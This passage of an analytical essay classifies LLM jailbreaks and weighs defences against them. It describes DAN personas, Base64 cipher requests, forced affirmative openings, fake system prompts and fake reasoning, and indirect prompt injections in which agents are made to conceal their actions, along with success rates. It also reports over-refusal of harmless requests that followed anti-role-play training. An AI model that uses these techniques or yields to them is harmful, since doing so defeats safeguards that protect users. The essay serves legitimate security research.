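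Role-play personas are harder to classify. The best known is DAN, short for "do anything now", a character without rules that users ask ChatGPT to play. *Do Anything Now* (2023) reproduces a widely copied version that gives the character ten points and takes away five for each refusal. Readers would probably call the fiction an excuse and the lost points a threat. The threat has a rough human counterpart. It is less clear that the fiction does, since an actor who plays a poisoner overrides no norm, though one who read out a working recipe for poison might. Testing the character and the threat separately would show which part matters. Until someone does this, a persona is best treated as a mixture.

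The last of the six is a persuasive message written by a program. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) builds on TAP, the attack in which a second model writes the prompts, by having that model write as an invented character, such as a doctor or a curious student. With Llama-3.3-70B as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 57.7% to 97.3%.

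How someone found an attack doesn't determine its type. A doctor's plea belongs with the hand-written persuasion, whoever wrote it, because a reader would recognise it as a reason. A meaningless string that worked would belong with the suffixes even if someone typed it by hand.

The doctor identity may not be what persuades the model. Each identity also came with two tactics, usually drawn at random from a list that included misspelling and encoding as well as persuasion and role-play. When Morasso and colleagues tested the parts separately, the tactics alone raised the success rate by 34.7 points, while the identities alone mainly increased the number of working prompts per request. The full method also sent the target about 90 messages per request instead of 56.

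Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, give indirect evidence that the attacker's skill matters. In about 6,000 exchanges between models, the answers tended to be more harmful when the attacker was larger relative to its target (correlation 0.51). One possible reason is that larger attackers write better messages, but they were also less likely to refuse to attack, and the researchers did not sort the messages by type.

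### A third class for requests in cipher

Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can convert a sentence to Base64 and back with a free tool. *Jailbroken* tested harmful requests that were written in Base64 and asked for the reply in Base64. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%.

A request written in cipher fits neither explanation well. Once decoded, it gives no reason to comply, and someone who would refuse it in English would still refuse it, so there is no situational override. It is also a poor adversarial example, because nobody searched for the string and the model reads it correctly. The attack can also survive a change of wording, since other ciphers can work if the model understands them.

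Ciphers therefore need a third class, for attacks that have a plain meaning but apply no pressure. Mismatched generalisation can explain why such attacks work, since safety training probably contained few requests in Base64. If this explanation is right, only a model that can read the cipher will fall for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave unclear or off-topic replies to 91% of the Base64 prompts and harmful answers to 3%.

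The third class also includes the instruction to begin with "Absolutely!". It exploits competing objectives rather than mismatched generalisation, but like a cipher it has a plain meaning and contains no cue. Gibberish suffixes may also exploit mismatched generalisation, as Cherepanova and Zou suspect, but nobody can write such a suffix by following a rule, as they can with a cipher.

The rewording check can usually separate the two. If a search finds an ending that asks for a table, and any other request for a table works as well, the ending belongs in the third class. If only that exact wording works, the ending is an adversarial example that happens to be readable.

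The explanation for ciphers has weak points. On GPT-4, encoding only the request got answers to 9% of requests and asking only for an encoded reply got 6%, so the combined attack's 34% came mostly from using both. *Jailbroken* suggests that the opening of the reply affects whether the model refuses, even in code, which makes the attack partly similar to telling the model to begin with "Absolutely!". The developers' training data are also private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair of weaknesses a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures "insufficiently understood".

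Many attacks combine the classes. On Claude v1.3, the enthusiastic opening worked on none of the requests, the ban on refusal words worked on 16% and Base64 worked on 38%, but a prompt that used all three worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the similar idea that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the mixture is further from anything in its safety training. An experimenter can sort the parts of such a prompt and estimate how much each contributes, but the prompt as a whole doesn't belong to a single class.

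### Jailbreaks that people write and share

The argument from gibberish concludes that many jailbreaks are adversarial examples. The largest collections of jailbreaks written by users give this little support. *Do Anything Now* gathered 1,405 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The average prompt was 555 tokens long, while a standard GCG suffix has 20. The researchers sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups and described the 11 largest. All 11 were readable, and they included personas, fake developer modes, orders to ignore earlier instructions and claims that this conversation was an exception to the usual rules.

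The collection may still have contained gibberish. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and the researchers did not describe these groups individually. Optimised suffixes share few words with each other, so a method that groups prompts by similar wording would scatter them among the smallest groups. The GCG paper also appeared only in July 2023, more than halfway through the collection period.

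*WildTeaming at Scale* started from 16,854 prompts that users had sent to chatbots. GPT-4 listed the tactics in each one, 105,438 in all, which the researchers merged into 5,688 clusters. Among the less familiar tactics were putting a content warning before the harmful material, disguising harm as humour and blaming the model for failing to comply. Only the last clearly puts pressure on the model. The collection also leans towards readable attacks, because prompts were included only if an automatic moderation tool had flagged the conversation and a small, lightly trained model gave a harmful answer. If that model couldn't read a cipher, prompts written in it would seldom be included.

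### Red-teaming competitions

Gray Swan is a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, in which people attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. In one held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 leading models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times. Some of the most common strategies were fake system prompts (which imitate the developer's instructions), text that imitates the model's own reasoning, and announcements that a new session had begun. The study doesn't report each strategy's share, and it doesn't list gibberish among the most common ones.

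Not all of these readable attacks are examples of situational override. A fake system prompt is a forged order, and someone who obeys a forged order may believe it is genuine and so override no norm. Part of the effect may come from the special markers around the text, which have meaning only for the model. An experimenter could test this by removing the markers and keeping the new instructions. Fake reasoning has even less of a human counterpart, since nobody can insert a thought into another person's head in that person's own voice. Counting every readable attack as evidence for the override explanation would therefore overstate its support.

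A later competition produced similar numbers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They hid instructions in material that an agent reads during its work, such as an email or a code file. To succeed, they also had to get the agent to conceal what it had done. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

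The rules of this competition made gibberish less likely. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants did not know which open model to build a string on. The hidden text also had to tell the agent which action to take, so a meaningless string alone would rarely be enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further rounds up to August 2026. The organisers gave the full data from the first round to the UK and US government institutes that test AI models, and those institutes could sort the successes by kind.

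Incident reports would be better evidence than competitions, which record what people try for prize money under set rules. But a report helps with this count only if it reproduces the prompt or at least describes the technique, because the damage alone doesn't show which class the attack belongs to.

### How the share depends on what is counted

Of these collections, only the one by Giarrusso and colleagues counts optimised strings separately. The students had two hours each to make the model do things such as give dangerous information, show bias or reveal a secret word. They lacked the time and equipment to search for new strings, but they could paste in published ones. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled every conversation by hand.

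A second count comes from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers working against Anthropic's safeguards. Two were optimised strings and 19 used ciphers. None of the 30 methods in *Jailbroken* is an optimised string. The ten techniques in *DecipherGuard* (2025) include none either, because it excluded any attack that needed feedback from the model for optimisation.

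| Collection | What is counted | Optimised strings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DecipherGuard* | Techniques | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| *Jailbroken* | Methods | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Techniques in their classification | 1 of 31 | 3% |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Attempts | 51 of 1,364 | 3.7% |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Successes | 12 of 185 | 6.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Jailbreaks in the catalogue | 2 of 28 | 7% |
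| Ball and colleagues | Types of jailbreak | 2 of 25 | 8% |

The technique in the third row is a category called lexical techniques, which also includes readable trigger phrases.

Optimised strings make up a larger share of successes than of attempts because they worked more often than the other attacks, at 23.5% against about 13%. With only 51 attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 14% and 37%. If $a$ is the share of attempts that use such strings, $r_g$ their success rate and $r_o$ the success rate of all other attacks, their share of the successes is

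$$\frac{a\,r_g}{a\,r_g + (1-a)\,r_o}$$

With $a = 0.037$, $r_g = 0.235$ and $r_o = 0.132$, this gives the 6.5% in the table. If the other attacks still work 13.2% of the time, but the strings work half the time against a small open model, the same 3.7% of attempts would produce about 13% of successes. If the strings work 1% of the time against a closed model, they would produce 0.3%. The strings' share of successes therefore depends on the target as much as on the attackers.

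Counting distinct strings gives the opposite result, that most known jailbreaks are gibberish. Liao and Sun found about 12,000 working strings for each of 23 requests to Llama-2-7B, or roughly 276,000 in total, which is more than four times the number of successes in the 2025 competition. This is a poor measure, because two strings that differ by one token count as two attacks, and all 276,000 came from a single method.

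So the word "many" is justified for the strings a search can produce, but not for the attacks people are known to use, of which optimised strings make up between 4% and 7% in the two direct counts. Altered images and random respelling would add to the group of attacks without a cue, but they aren't counted separately in these collections.

Ciphers and optimised strings make up 21 of the 28 jailbreaks (75%) in the catalogue by Zhu and colleagues, though at least five of the ciphers also manipulate the model's persona. This supports a weaker claim, that jailbreaks whose main device has no counterpart in the situations people face may well be common among expert attackers. Most of these jailbreaks belong to the third class. Among the students, disguised requests appeared in only 10% of the conversations, while invented roles and scenarios appeared in 51%. The experts probably used ciphers so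 often because they were working against software that screens text for dangerous content.

### Different remedies

Defences against adversarial examples can exploit the oddness of the input or its fragility. A perplexity filter relies on oddness, so it has little chance against AutoDAN's prompts. Randomised smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues also mention, makes several copies of a message, changes each one slightly at random and follows the majority of the model's responses. Suppose a string survives a random change 30% of the time, roughly as Cherepanova and Zou's did, and the copies are independent. The string then works in at least three of five copies only about 16% of the time, whereas a plea from a sister would survive in nearly all the copies.

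If a jailbreak works through a cue, the model has to learn that the cue doesn't justify the answer. Developers can teach it this by training it on many readable attacks paired with refusals. Morasso and colleagues did this with the attacks their program had found, and the share of harmful prompts that the model recognised rose from 36% to 99%. If the test attacks came from the same program, a new kind of pressure might still work.

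Training against a cue can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Jailbroken* cites evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack the paper tested on it failed. But the model also refused a harmless question placed inside the same role-play prompts, and for every harmful request at least one of the other attacks worked. *WildTeaming at Scale* tries to avoid over-refusal with a training set of 262,000 examples that includes harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Claims of authority can also be handled as people ordinarily handle them, by checking the person's credentials outside the conversation.

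For ciphers, neither a filter for odd text nor training against pressure addresses the cause. *Jailbroken* argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety measures must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A screening program that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it. Safety training therefore has to cover every language or code the model learns to read. Larger models don't solve this by themselves and can make it worse, since GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't.

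One defence does not depend on why a jailbreak works. A separate classifier checks the user's message together with the model's reply and blocks the exchange if the content is dangerous, whether a plea, a cipher or a line of gibberish produced it. Zhu and colleagues describe such classifiers as the main safeguard in commercial systems and the most effective of those they discuss, and most of their 28 jailbreaks do not defeat the current ones. But the classifier has to be able to read any code used in the reply, and because it is itself a trained network, it can have adversarial examples of its own.
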